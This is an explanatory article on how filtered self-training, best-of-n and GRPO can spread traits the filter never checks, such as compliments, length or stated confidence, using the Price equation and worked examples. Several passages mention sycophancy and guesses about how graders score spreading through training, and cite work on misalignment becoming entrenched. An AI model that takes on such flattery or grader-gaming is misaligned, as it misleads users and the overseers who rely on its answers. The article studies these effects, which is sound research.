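# How filtered self-training spreads traits it does not select for

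## How a model is trained on its own passing answers

Filtered self-training is a way to improve a language model using text the model wrote. Developers give the model a set of prompts, sample several outputs for each, keep the outputs that pass a test, and train the model on those outputs. They need a way to check answers, but no human-written solutions. Companies now rely heavily on this method and its close relatives to build models that solve mathematics problems and write code.

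The test is usually narrow. A checker for school mathematics, for example, compares one number with another and ignores the rest of the text. But an output that passes also has a length, a tone and a line of reasoning, and it may contain a compliment to the user or a guess about how someone will grade the answer. Training reproduces all of these. If one of these properties is more common in passing outputs than in the model's outputs overall, the trained model will tend to show more of it, even though the test does not check for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) named this effect in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and tied it to the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology.

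A trait is any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity. It is untargeted if the test neither refers to it nor measures it. Hitchhiking occurs when an untargeted trait grows or declines because it is more or less common among the outputs that training favours. The test is called the filter, and the share of outputs it keeps is the pass rate. A round is one cycle of sampling, filtering and training.

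### The loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next ones. Because the draws are random, one prompt can yield many different outputs, some better than others. A round works on that spread:

1. Sample several outputs for each prompt from the current model.
2. Run the filter on every output and discard the failures.
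3. Fine-tune the model on the rest, that is, adjust its weights so that those outputs become more probable.

The developers then go back to the first step with the updated model.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, wrote down the distribution that a round aims at. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the current model answers prompt x with output y, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. The target is then

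q(y | x) = r(x, y) · p(y | x) / (pass rate on x).

The training target gives failing outputs zero probability and multiplies the probability of every passing output by one over the pass rate. At a pass rate of 25%, each passing output becomes four times as likely. Clumsy and elegant passing outputs therefore stay in the same proportion to each other. Fine-tuning only approximates this target, because all prompts share one set of weights and a change made for one output alters the probability of others.

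### What the filter checks and what training copies

Take the prompt "Three pencils cost 45p. What do eight pencils cost?" The right answer is 120p. Suppose the model returns these four answers.

| Answer | Text | Final number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One line: 15p each, so 120p | 120 | pass |
| B | Compliments the question, finds the unit price, multiplies, checks the product by dividing | 120 | pass |
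| C | Compliments the question, multiplies 45 by 3 to get 135, subtracts 15 for no stated reason | 120 | pass |
| D | Uses the right method, says it is not certain, slips in the last multiplication | 110 | fail |

The filter uses only the column of final numbers, but the fine-tuning step uses the whole text of A, B and C. Fine-tuning minimizes a loss equal to minus the sum of log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens) over every token of every kept answer. This sum gives every token the same weight, whether or not it helped the answer pass, so the words of the compliment count as much as the words that divide 45 by 3.

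So the training set differs from the sample in ways unrelated to the question about pencils. Compliments appear in two of the four sampled answers and two of the three training answers. Admitted uncertainty drops from one answer in four to none, and Answer C's bogus arithmetic rises from a quarter of the sample to a third of the training data. On a single prompt, these shifts are due to chance. Over thousands of prompts, most chance shifts cancel out, but a shift persists if the trait is correlated with passing.

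### From STaR to GRPO

The method has produced cases like answer C from the start. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model with 6 billion parameters write a short explanation before each answer, and kept the explanation only if the answer was right. They assumed that explanations leading to right answers were better, and did not check them. When the model failed a question, they showed it the correct answer, had it write an explanation leading to it, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint. One of their tests used multiple-choice questions with five options, so a guess would be right about a fifth of the time, however poor the reasoning. Some of the passing explanations were circular: the answer must have a certain property, this option has it, so this is the answer.

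When Zelikman and colleagues made the sampling more random, the model reached more right answers by wrong reasoning, and its written working in arithmetic became nonsense. The style of its explanations also drifted away from the initial examples over the rounds, though much less when those examples stayed in the prompt. This drift may not have been hitchhiking, because nobody measured whether the newer style correlated with passing, but it is an early record of style changing under a filter that checks only answers.

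The loop resembles an earlier method, expert iteration (2017), in which a tree search finds better outputs than the model would produce unaided and the model learns to imitate them. ReST, published in 2023, scored outputs on a continuous scale and raised the cut-off in successive stages of training. Singh and colleagues simplified ReST to a pass-or-fail test, applied it to mathematics and programming problems, and restarted each round's training from the original model to limit drift. Gains shrank after a couple of rounds. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, also from 2023, is in its basic form one round of the loop, though developers now also use the name for repeated versions.

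For the many tasks that have no answer to check against, developers often use best-of-n. They sample n outputs, score each with a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people or another judge would prefer), and train on the top scorer. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) list the Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 models among those whose training used rejection sampling or best-of-n. They also prove that picking the top scorer makes a trait more common if higher-scoring outputs are more likely to show it, and that a larger n then strengthens the effect.

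All of these methods throw failures away. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, makes use of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model's own outputs earn rewards and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. GRPO scores each output against the others for the same prompt:

score = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

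For the pencil answers the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.43. Each passing answer scores +0.58, and D scores −1.73. In the standard version every token gets its answer's score, so training pushes down D's admission of uncertainty and its correct method three times as hard as it pushes up the compliment in B. If only one answer had passed, it would have scored +1.73. If all four pass or all four fail, every score is zero and the prompt has no effect. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual reasoning steps, which assigns credit more precisely but requires a second model to judge the steps.

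GRPO is thus a graded filter, so it can pass on traits differently from a filter that only keeps or discards answers. Rejection sampling makes a trait that is common in failed answers rarer only by leaving those answers out, while GRPO trains against the trait directly. The two methods also draw on different prompts. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran both on the same counting problems with a 4-billion-parameter model. In one set, 34 of 100 prompts were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 answers that rejection sampling kept came from the hard prompts. With rejection sampling, the model therefore mostly copies whatever is typical of its answers to easy prompts.

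When both methods trained only on prompts that the starting model could sometimes solve, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy on a separate set of test problems, and one round of rejection sampling reached 66.9%. Three rounds of rejection sampling with fresh samples closed 3.2 points of that gap. The GRPO models also produced longer reasoning. The experiment used one synthetic task and one small model, so the differences may not be the same size in other settings, but it shows that evidence about one method does not automatically hold for the other.

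Recent training pipelines combine the two methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, trained only with GRPO, using 16 outputs per question and rewards for the correct final answer and the required format. The developers deliberately did not constrain the content of the reasoning. For the full R1 model, they ran reinforcement learning, sampled from the result, kept about 600,000 correct reasoning outputs for fine-tuning, and then ran reinforcement learning again. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, uses rejection sampling at the same stage but with a stricter filter. The final answer must be right, another model must judge the reasoning coherent and free of repetition, and the developers favour questions on which the samples agree.

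*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using GRPO to train separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other domains, then training a single student model to match the output distributions of more than ten of them. A habit a specialist picked up is part of the distribution the student learns to match, so it can reach the final model without passing another filter.

Parts of the training setup other than the filter the developers wrote may also affect which answers are kept. DeepSeek's computing cluster can interrupt a model mid-answer. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting unfinished ones from scratch would bias the training data towards short answers. The V4 engineers instead save each token as the model produces it and resume from the last one saved. Chaudhry gave a score of zero to any answer that reached 4,352 tokens, which made length part of the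 test even though the answer check ignores it.

### Faulty rewards, helpful traits and passengers

A trait can become more common in this kind of training because the judge rewards it, because it helps an output pass, or because it occurs alongside something that helps.

If the judge rewards the trait itself, the reward is faulty and the judge needs to be fixed. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer usually won will tend to score long answers higher whatever they contain, and training with that reward will lengthen the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* guarded against this by making the preferred and rejected answers in its comparison data similar in length. Because the trait is part of what the reward measures, even if nobody intended it to be, this is not hitchhiking in the strict sense.

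A helpful trait is one that the filter does not test for but that raises the chance of passing on the training tasks, such as a habit of checking arithmetic. Another example is writing an explicit answer line. Chaudhry's scorer searched for the number first on an answer line and then elsewhere in the text, and gave no credit for format. After one round of rejection sampling, the share of sampled outputs with an explicit answer line rose from 77% to between 82% and 85%. A clear answer line makes the scorer less likely to pick up a stray number, though part of the rise may only mean that more outputs reached an answer. Whether a trait is helpful depends on the training tasks. If users' suggested answers are usually right in those tasks, adopting them helps the model pass, but the resulting habit is sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) when the suggestions are wrong.

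A passenger trait spreads through training without raising the pass rate. Soubki and colleagues showed this in a simulation where every possible answer had a hidden quality and the reward depended only on that quality. They also attached a label to some answers, more often to good ones, and training on the reward made the label more common. A language model might pair compliments with careful working because it learned both from the writing of patient tutors. Selecting for careful working would then make compliments more common too, even though an equally careful model without them would score just as well.

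In all of these cases, the trait becomes more common as the reward rises, so telling them apart requires an experiment. One can delete the compliment from a finished answer, change nothing else, and score it again. If the score drops, the judge was rewarding compliments. If it doesn't, one can prevent the model from writing compliments while it works and see whether it passes less often. A lower pass rate suggests that the trait helps the model pass, while an unchanged rate suggests that it is a passenger. Someone who has the finished model but not the judge cannot run the rescoring test.

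DeepSeek came close to running the suppression test. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and its reward had no term for this. For R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language, and performance fell slightly. That suggests language mixing had been mildly helpful, although adding any reward term might reduce accuracy somewhat. The new reward also made language a targeted trait.

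### The source of the idea in biology

Darwin described the pattern in the 1869 edition of *On the Origin of Species*, in a passage Soubki and colleagues quote. He wrote that a breeder who selects one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

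In 1974, John Maynard Smith and John Haigh described a genetic mechanism they called the hitch-hiking effect. When a useful mutation spreads through a population, variants near it on the same chromosome spread too, until recombination (the shuffling of chromosome segments between generations) separates them. A sampled output is a little like a stretch of chromosome, because training copies it whole. Other samples separate the compliment from the good arithmetic when they contain one without the other.

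In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it, using the example of a child's toy that sieves balls by size. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness, because size determines which balls fit through the holes. Passenger traits are like the colour, while helpful traits are like the size because they cause outputs to pass. Hitchhiking as defined here includes both, so it is broader than the genetic term.

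Sober's distinction also casts doubt on the opening example in Soubki and colleagues' paper, the half-metre tail of the male long-tailed widowbird. They present the tail as a trait that goes with fitness without causing it. Yet in the 1982 experiment they cite, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers onto some males' tails, and those males mated more successfully. The females were responding to the tail itself, whatever its effect on surviving offspring. The tail is therefore more like a long answer given to a judge that rewards length than like a green ball in Sober's sieve.

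## What one round of filtering does to a trait

In 1970 George Price published a formula for how the average of a characteristic changes from one generation to the next. It requires only two populations and a rule linking each member of the second to a member of the first. Because it doesn't involve genes, it also applies to a language model before and after a training step, where the population is the set of outputs the model might write.

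### The Price equation for a model's outputs

Soubki and colleagues derive the equation for pairs of a prompt x and an output y. They need four quantities:

- P(x, y) is the probability of the pair before the training step, and P′(x, y) is its probability afterwards.
- s(x, y), the trait score, measures how much of the trait the pair shows. For compliments it could be 1 or 0, and for length a number of tokens.
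- T, the trait level, is the average of s over all pairs, with each pair weighted by its probability.
- ω(x, y) = P′(x, y) / P(x, y) is the reweighting. It equals 2 for an output that has become twice as likely and 0 for one that has disappeared.

Write E[…] for an average over the old probabilities. E[ω] is always 1, because the new probabilities add up to 1. (This assumes that training makes nothing possible that was impossible before, which is safe for a language model, since it gives every string of tokens at least a minute probability.) To average something over the new probabilities, one can multiply it by ω and average over the old ones. If s′ is the trait score after the step and Δs = s′ − s, the change in the trait level is

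ΔT = E[ω s′] − E[s]

= E[ω s] − E[s] + E[ω Δs]

= Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The last line uses the definition of covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Because E[ω] is 1, Cov(ω, s) equals E[ω s] − E[s].

Cov(ω, s) is the selection term. It is positive when outputs that show more of the trait tend to become more likely. E[ω Δs] is the transmission term, which covers changes in the trait score of an individual output.

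We can check this with the four answers to the pencil question, each of which starts with probability 1/4. The filter keeps A, B and C, so ω is 4/3 for them and 0 for D. Only B and C contain a compliment, so E[ω s] is 2/3, E[s] is 1/2, and the selection term is 1/6. This matches the rise in the share of answers with a compliment, from two in four to two in three.

In biology the transmission term matters because offspring differ from their parents. For a trait of the text itself, such as opening with a compliment, the same answer gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it, so Δs is zero and the selection term accounts for the whole change. This may not hold for a trait measured inside the model, as the strength of its internal activity in a certain direction. Training may rotate the direction that represents the trait, and the same text then gets a different score. Soubki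 and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by freezing the layers up to the one they measured. A similar problem can arise with text if the model being trained also judges how flattering its answers are, because training may change the scores it gives to the same answers.

### A pass-or-fail filter

With a pass-or-fail filter, one can write down the target reweighting before any training happens. It is ω = r / pass rate, where r is again 1 for a passing output and 0 for a failing one. For a trait read off the text, the Price equation becomes

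change in trait level = Cov(pass, trait) / pass rate.

*The general version of Hamilton's rule* gives a form of the equation that leads to the same result. This form uses raw fitness (the biologist's counterpart of ω) and multiplies the change on the left-hand side by the average fitness. If fitness means passing the filter, the average fitness is the pass rate.

Many traits are either present or absent. Let p be the share of outputs with the trait, a the pass rate of outputs that have it, and b the pass rate of those that don't. A share pa of all outputs has the trait and passes, and a share (1 − p)b lacks it and passes. Among the outputs kept, therefore,

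new prevalence = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is Bayes' rule for the probability that an output has the trait, given that it passed. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that Bayesian updating is the same kind of reweighting, with the likelihood of the data in the role of fitness.

Suppose 10% of outputs show a trait (p), and 60% of those pass the filter (a), against 50% of the rest (b). Of 1,000 outputs, 100 have the trait and 60 of them pass, while 450 of the other 900 pass. The trait therefore appears in 60 of the 510 kept outputs, or 11.8%. The covariance between the trait and passing gives the same answer. For a trait that is either present or absent, it equals p(1 − p)(a − b), which is 0.009 here. Dividing by the overall pass rate of 0.51 gives a rise of 1.8 percentage points.

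The formula is easier to read in odds. Filtering multiplies the odds of the trait by a/b, which here raises them from 1:9 to 1.2:9. The effect therefore depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, not the gap between them. On a harder set of problems, with pass rates of 15% and 5%, the gap is still ten points, but the odds triple and the trait rises from 10% to 25%. Pass rates of 6% and 5% have the same effect as 60% and 50%, so a lower pass rate is not dangerous in itself.

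The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a trait that is present or absent. It is zero when every output has the trait or none does, so filtering cannot change how common the trait is. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) uses regression to state the general rule that the selection term equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to the trait. This holds even when the line fits poorly. For example, if answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens are equally common and have pass rates of 20%, 80% and 20%, length affects passing, but the best-fitting line is flat and the average stays at 200 tokens. The filter does narrow the spread, because 200-token answers go from a third of the sample to two thirds of the kept set.

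The formula doesn't depend on why a and b differ, so a helpful trait and a passenger trait with the same pass rates gain the same amount from one round.

### Easy prompts and hard prompts

The pass rates a and b can differ even when the trait is unrelated to passing on any individual prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 90% of answers pass and 80% sound confident. On hard prompts, 10% pass and 20% sound confident. Within each kind of prompt, confident and hesitant answers pass equally often.

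| | Answers sampled | Passes | Confident passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 1,000 | 900 | 720 |
| Hard prompts | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| All prompts | 2,000 | 1,000 | 740 |

Filtering raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 74% because nine tenths of the passing answers come from easy prompts, where the model sounds confident. If the developers keep the same number of passing answers for every prompt, the share in the training data returns to 50%.

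In a discussion of animals that live in groups, Gardner splits the total covariance into a part between groups, which compares their averages, and a part within groups. If the groups are prompts, the between-prompt part here is 24 percentage points and the within-prompt part is zero.

The 74% is the share of confident answers in the training data, and the trained model need not match it. A model that reproduced the kept answers prompt by prompt would still sound confident on 80% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, which is no change. A model that learned only the overall rate would sound confident 74% of the time, even on hard prompts. A model that trains on its own fresh samples starts near the harmless end of this range. It already treats easy and hard prompts differently, and the kept answers match its habits on each, so on average they do not raise or lower its confidence. The risk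 is larger when the learner is a different model from the one that wrote the answers, or an earlier version of it, as in Singh and colleagues' method, which restarts every round from the original model. Such a learner may not yet distinguish easy prompts from hard ones in the same way, and a training set made up mostly of easy prompts has few hard examples to learn the difference from.

### What GRPO's comparison within a prompt changes

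GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so it never pools passing answers across prompts. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculated that when every reward is 1 or 0, a passing answer gets a score of √((1 − pass rate) / pass rate) and a failing answer gets −√(pass rate / (1 − pass rate)).

| Pass rate on the prompt | Score of a passing answer | Score of a failing answer |
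|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.00 |

The scores for each prompt average zero. In the example above, nine in ten confident answers to an easy prompt score +0.33 and the tenth scores −3, so confident answers average zero. The same holds for hesitant answers and for hard prompts. Easy prompts still produce more passes, but the extra passes no longer give them more weight, so the between-prompt correlation no longer has an effect.

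Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a prompt's average reward makes an update computed from fresh samples less noisy without changing its expected direction. Dividing by the standard deviation changes that direction because it changes how much each prompt counts. If a small step changes each output's probability in proportion to its score, the trait on a given prompt moves in proportion to Cov(pass, trait) divided by the standard deviation of the reward. That standard deviation is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.3 at 10% or 90%, so the same covariance moves the trait about 1.7 times as much at 10% or 90% as at 50%.

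Chance also does the most damage on those prompts. If nine of ten answers pass, the one failure carries as much weight as the nine passes combined, and that weight also applies to its irrelevant quirks.

The comparison does not remove a correlation within a prompt. Mroueh also derived the ideal result of a GRPO update that includes a penalty for straying from a reference model. On a given prompt, the update multiplies the reference probability of every passing output by one factor and that of every failing output by a smaller one. As under a filter, the proportions among passing outputs stay the same, and so do those among failing outputs. The trait level on the prompt therefore depends only on how far the pass rate moves. In the earlier example, 11.8% of passing outputs and 8.2% of failing ones had the trait. If a GRPO update raises the pass rate from 51% to 80%, the trait goes from 10%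 to 11.0%. A filter that discards every failure raises it to 11.8% in one round. Mroueh's result leaves out clipping (a limit GRPO normally places on the size of each update) and assumes a model flexible enough to fit any distribution, so real updates only approximate it.

### Picking the top scorer

Best-of-n has no fixed pass mark. Whether an output survives depends on what else the model sampled, so the formula with a and b does not apply directly. Africa and Mani's Proposition 3.2, a result about top scorers, covers this case. They state it for misaligned behaviour, but the proof works for any trait that is present or absent.

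One round of filtering draws k independent samples for a fixed prompt, scores each one, and keeps the top scorer, breaking ties at random. Let η(s) be the share of outputs with score s that show the trait. If η never falls as the score rises, the kept output is at least as likely to show the trait as a single random sample, and drawing more samples never reduces that likelihood. If η never rises with the score, the kept output is at most as likely to show the trait as a single random sample, and drawing more samples never increases that likelihood.

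The proof compares the highest-scoring of the k samples with the first sample. The top score is at least the first sample's score, so if η never falls as the score rises, η is at least as large at the top score. This holds for every draw, so it also holds on average. The average of η at the first sample's score is the ordinary rate of the trait, because the first sample is a random output. The average of η at the top score is the rate among kept outputs, because once the kept output's score is known, the other samples' scores give no further information about whether it has the trait. The rate among kept outputs is therefore at least the ordinary rate. An extra sample can't lower the top score, so by the same argument the rate among kept outputs doesn't fall as k grows.

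Africa and Mani state the result as a strict increase in their main text, but in the appendix they prove only that the trait's rate after filtering is at least its rate before. The appendix version is correct, because the rate stays the same if η is flat or there is only one sample. A strict increase requires at least two samples, scores that vary, and an η that rises somewhere in the range of scores that occur. The proposition's title also includes "iff", but the proof runs in only one direction. A steadily rising η is sufficient for the trait to spread, but not necessary.

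When η both rises and falls, the result depends on k. Suppose low, middle and high scores are equally common. In one case the trait appears in 10%, 20% and 30% of outputs at those scores. In another it appears in 10%, 40% and 20%.

| Samples per prompt | Trait among kept outputs, rising η | Trait among kept outputs, η with a peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| 8 | 29.6% | 20.8% |

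With the peaked curve, two samples make the trait more common than it was at the start, and eight make it rarer. In both cases, as k grows very large, the trait's rate approaches its rate among the highest-scoring outputs, 30% or 20%. A developer who measures the effect at one value of k cannot assume it has the same sign at another.

The proposition is a special case of the selection term. If no two outputs tie, picking the best of k samples multiplies an output's probability by k · s^(k − 1), where s is the share of outputs that score below it. With four samples, an output at the median becomes half as likely as before, and one at the top becomes four times as likely. This multiplier rises with the score, so it has a positive covariance with the trait if the trait also becomes more common as the score rises.

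Because best-of-n keeps one output per prompt, easy prompts cannot crowd out hard ones. They can still distort estimates of η, because the proposition concerns single prompts and the data may combine many. If answers to easy prompts both score higher and sound more confident, a curve drawn from all prompts together will slope upwards even if the curve for each prompt is flat.

Africa and Mani also use η as a diagnostic. If the curve is flat, choosing among samples should barely affect the trait, so a large change after training must have some other cause. They found large changes despite flat curves in most of their experiments. They suspect that the procedure used to produce training texts can make them differ from the model's usual outputs even when it doesn't choose between candidates.

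### Why the Price equation is not a forecast

Gardner defends the equation as a definition of exactly what counts as selection in any system, before anyone has built a model of it. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing by itself, and repeats an old joke that critics have used against it, in which a footballer says that his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". The footballer's answer is correct but doesn't help with tactics.

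Frank's 2025 paper is about this same generality. Starting from the Price equation, he writes natural selection, Bayesian updating, Newton's method, and two standard ways to train neural networks, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, as variants of a single formula. The formula is a sum of three terms: a force that improves performance, rescaled by a factor that reflects how curved or constrained the parameter space is; a bias, such as momentum; and random noise. He also separates two uses of the equation that are easy to confuse. One can observe a population before and after a change and define ω as the ratio, in which case the equation holds whatever happened, or start with the population and a rule for ω and calculate what comes next.

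The pass-or-fail formula can be used for prediction. It gives the exact make-up of the kept set, and it predicts the trained model's behaviour to the extent that fine-tuning reaches its target. Soubki and colleagues can compute the change in a language model only after training it, because calculating ω requires the probabilities that the updated model gives to a set of outputs. This is why they call their method "accounting". In an infinite sample, their totals would necessarily match the observed change, so a match in practice shows that they sampled enough outputs and measured the probabilities correctly.

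Despite its name, the selection term can be nonzero even when nothing has been filtered. For example, a model fine-tuned on a chemistry textbook with no compliments in it may give fewer compliments afterwards. The selection term is then negative, because outputs with compliments have become less likely, and it accounts for the whole decline. Soubki and colleagues count an untargeted trait as a hitchhiker if its selection term, averaged over training, is nonzero. For traits measured directly from the text, this definition includes every untargeted trait whose level changes, whatever the cause.

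Frank (2026) states in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that a decomposition of this kind only describes a change, and that interpreting it causally requires a further assumption about what would have happened otherwise. For a filter, a natural comparison is a round that keeps the same number of outputs per prompt but chooses them at random. If the trait grows as much in that round, the filter did not cause the growth.

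Even a correct causal account of one round does not determine what happens in the next. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives this problem its usual name, dynamical insufficiency. The covariance may be different in the next generation, and the equation does not specify how it changes. Soubki and colleagues note that a forecast would need an extra rule for how the model and the trait measurements evolve. Such a rule is easy to find in simple cases. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* points out that in a population with only two types, the average determines the whole distribution, so the equation can be applied repeatedly. This works for a trait that is either present or absent and has constant pass rates a and b, because the new prevalence can be put back into the formula as p. In practice, a and b change as the model learns, so a forecast also needs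 a rule for how they change.

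## When a trait keeps growing over many rounds

The simplest assumptions for later rounds are that the pass rates stay fixed, at a with the trait and b without it, and that each trained model shows the trait exactly as often as its training data did. Each round then multiplies the odds of the trait by a/b, so n rounds multiply them by (a/b)ⁿ.

### Compounding at constant pass rates

In the earlier example, a trait starts in 10% of outputs. Outputs with the trait pass the filter 60% of the time and outputs without it pass 50% of the time, so the trait's odds grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. The trait could be a helpful one, such as checking one's arithmetic.

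| Rounds completed | Outputs with the trait | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 21.7% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 40.8% | 54.1% |
| 15 | 63.1% | 56.3% |
| 20 | 81.0% | 58.1% |
| 30 | 96.3% | 59.6% |

Over twenty rounds the trait goes from rare to dominant, while the pass rate, which developers watch, rises by seven points. The trait spreads slowly at first, fastest when about half of outputs have it, and slowly again as it nears all of them. A trait that starts in one output in a thousand appears in only about six in a thousand after ten rounds, so an early check could easily miss it. It takes 38 rounds to reach half of all outputs.

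The assumptions behind this table are in tension. If training reproduced the kept outputs word for word on the same prompts, every output in the next round would pass. Both pass rates would be 100%, and the trait would stay at 11.8%, its level after the first round. For the trait to keep growing, training must copy how often it appears but leave the model about as likely as before to make its other mistakes. That is more plausible when each round uses new prompts and the model picks up habits more easily than skill. Under the same assumptions, restarting each round from the original model does not change the results, provided the newest model writes the next set of outputs.

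### Why a passenger trait levels off

A trait can become more common even if it does not improve the pass rate. For example, a model might start by using good methods, which pass 90% of the time, and bad methods, which pass 30% of the time, equally often. The trait might appear in 60% of outputs that use a good method and 20% of those that use a bad one. Each round of filtering triples the odds of a good method, so the trait becomes more common too.

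| Rounds completed | Good methods | Pass rate with the trait | Pass rate without it | Outputs with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 84.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 87.9% | 79.1% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 85.9% | 58.6% |

The trait levels off at about 60%, its share among good methods. In the first round it looks stronger than the helpful trait did, because outputs with it pass 1.5 times as often as the rest. That ratio comes entirely from the mix of methods. Among outputs that use a good method, those with the trait pass no more often than those without it, so the difference in pass rates disappears as the bad methods do. A forecast that held the ratio at 1.5 would wrongly put the trait's share at 97% after ten rounds.

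A passenger trait can reach 100% only if every surviving method carries it. It can also decline. If the trait appeared in 20% of good-method outputs and 60% of bad-method ones, its overall share would fall from 40% to 30%, then 24%, then 21.4%, and level off at 20%.

The simulation by Soubki and colleagues, in which the reward depends only on an answer's hidden quality, follows a passenger trait through 2,000 GRPO updates. It has 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, or 8,192 pairs, and the quality z of each pair comes from a standard bell curve. To decide which pairs carry the trait, they calculated

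m = μ + γz + √(1 − γ²) · ξ,

where ξ is random noise unrelated to quality, and gave the trait to every pair with m above zero. The constant μ sets how common the trait is at the start, and γ, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how closely it goes with quality. All 16 answers start out equally likely. Each update samples eight answers to each of 64 prompts, so each prompt comes up about 250 times in a run.

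The qualities and rewards were the same throughout, but the trait rose when γ was positive and fell when it was negative, across five runs per setting. The reward followed the same course in every setting, so a developer who watched only the reward could not have told whether the trait was spreading or shrinking. The trait also has a ceiling in this simulation. If training continued until only the best answer to each prompt survived, the trait would end at its share among those best answers, which is about 83% for a trait that starts at 50% with γ = 0.5.

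The simulation stores separate probabilities for each of its 512 prompts, so updating one prompt does not affect the others. The trait therefore never spreads between prompts, and the rise in its average combines 512 separate changes. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a trait it learns on one prompt may appear on others, including those where it doesn't help.

### Traits that are too rare to select

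A filter cannot favour a trait that appears in none of the outputs. A language model could in principle write anything, so in practice the limit is the number of samples. If a trait appears in one output in 10,000, a round of 8,000 samples has a 45% chance of containing no example of it.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a rare behaviour needs before training picks it up in small language models of 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on games played by a Bayesian player, so they knew exactly what the models had learned to expect before reinforcement learning began. When the right action was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups of attempts in which the action wins predicted which runs would learn it, and about 35 such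 groups gave even odds. If the action wins in one group in a thousand, a run needs about 35,000 groups to reach even odds. Changing the learning rate, the optimizer or the model size moved the threshold, but the expected number of winning groups still predicted the outcome.

The reward in those experiments targeted the action directly. A trait that only raises the pass rate from 50% to 60% is reinforced much less each time it appears, so it probably needs to appear many more times. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the same reasoning to motivations, which a reward can only act on if the model tries them out during training.

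If filtering only changes how often a model does things it already does, self-training should improve results on problems the model sometimes solves and do little for those it almost never solves. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Gains* on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, over three rounds of 256 problems each. They tried three forms of self-training, including STaR, which keeps correct answers, and one that kept answers matching the majority of eight samples. For comparison, they also tried distillation, training Qwen3-8B on answers from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with the same filter as STaR.

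The test included 22 competition problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation improved performance on 8 to 11 of them, and self-training on 0 to 2. In a regression, distillation's better overall performance did not fully explain its advantage on these problems. The results were inconclusive on the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved.

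These comparisons are easy to get wrong. Xu and colleagues evaluated an untrained copy of the model twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time. In the second evaluation, it solved 7 of the 25 problems it had failed in the first, each by luck and only once. Chance can make a rare trait appear to grow in the same way, and putting an untrained copy through the same measurements shows how much of an apparent rise is noise.

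Three rounds of light fine-tuning cannot show what much longer reinforcement learning might do. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue that reinforcement learning can combine basic skills into new strategies. They worked in an artificial grammar, where they knew what the model had seen in pretraining. Their finding is compatible with the three-round result. A model that already has the parts of a habit may combine them by chance in some output, and selection can then act on the combination.

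### A gap that outlasts competence

A helpful trait stops growing once the model does just as well without it. Suppose checking catches one error in five. When unchecked answers fail half the time, the pass rates are 50% without checking and 60% with it, as in the first table, and the odds of checking double in about four rounds. Once unchecked answers fail only a tenth of the time, the pass rates are 90% and 92%. The odds then grow by a factor of 1.02 per round and take about 32 rounds to double. If developers replace solved problems with harder ones, the difference in pass rates remains and the trait keeps growing.

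If a trait also causes some failures, it can spread at first and then decline. Checking makes answers longer, so suppose 3% of checked answers hit a length limit and fail. At the start, checked answers still pass more often than unchecked ones, at 58% against 50%. Once the error rate of unchecked answers falls below about 13%, the length limit causes more failures than checking prevents, and the same filter that spread the habit starts to remove it.

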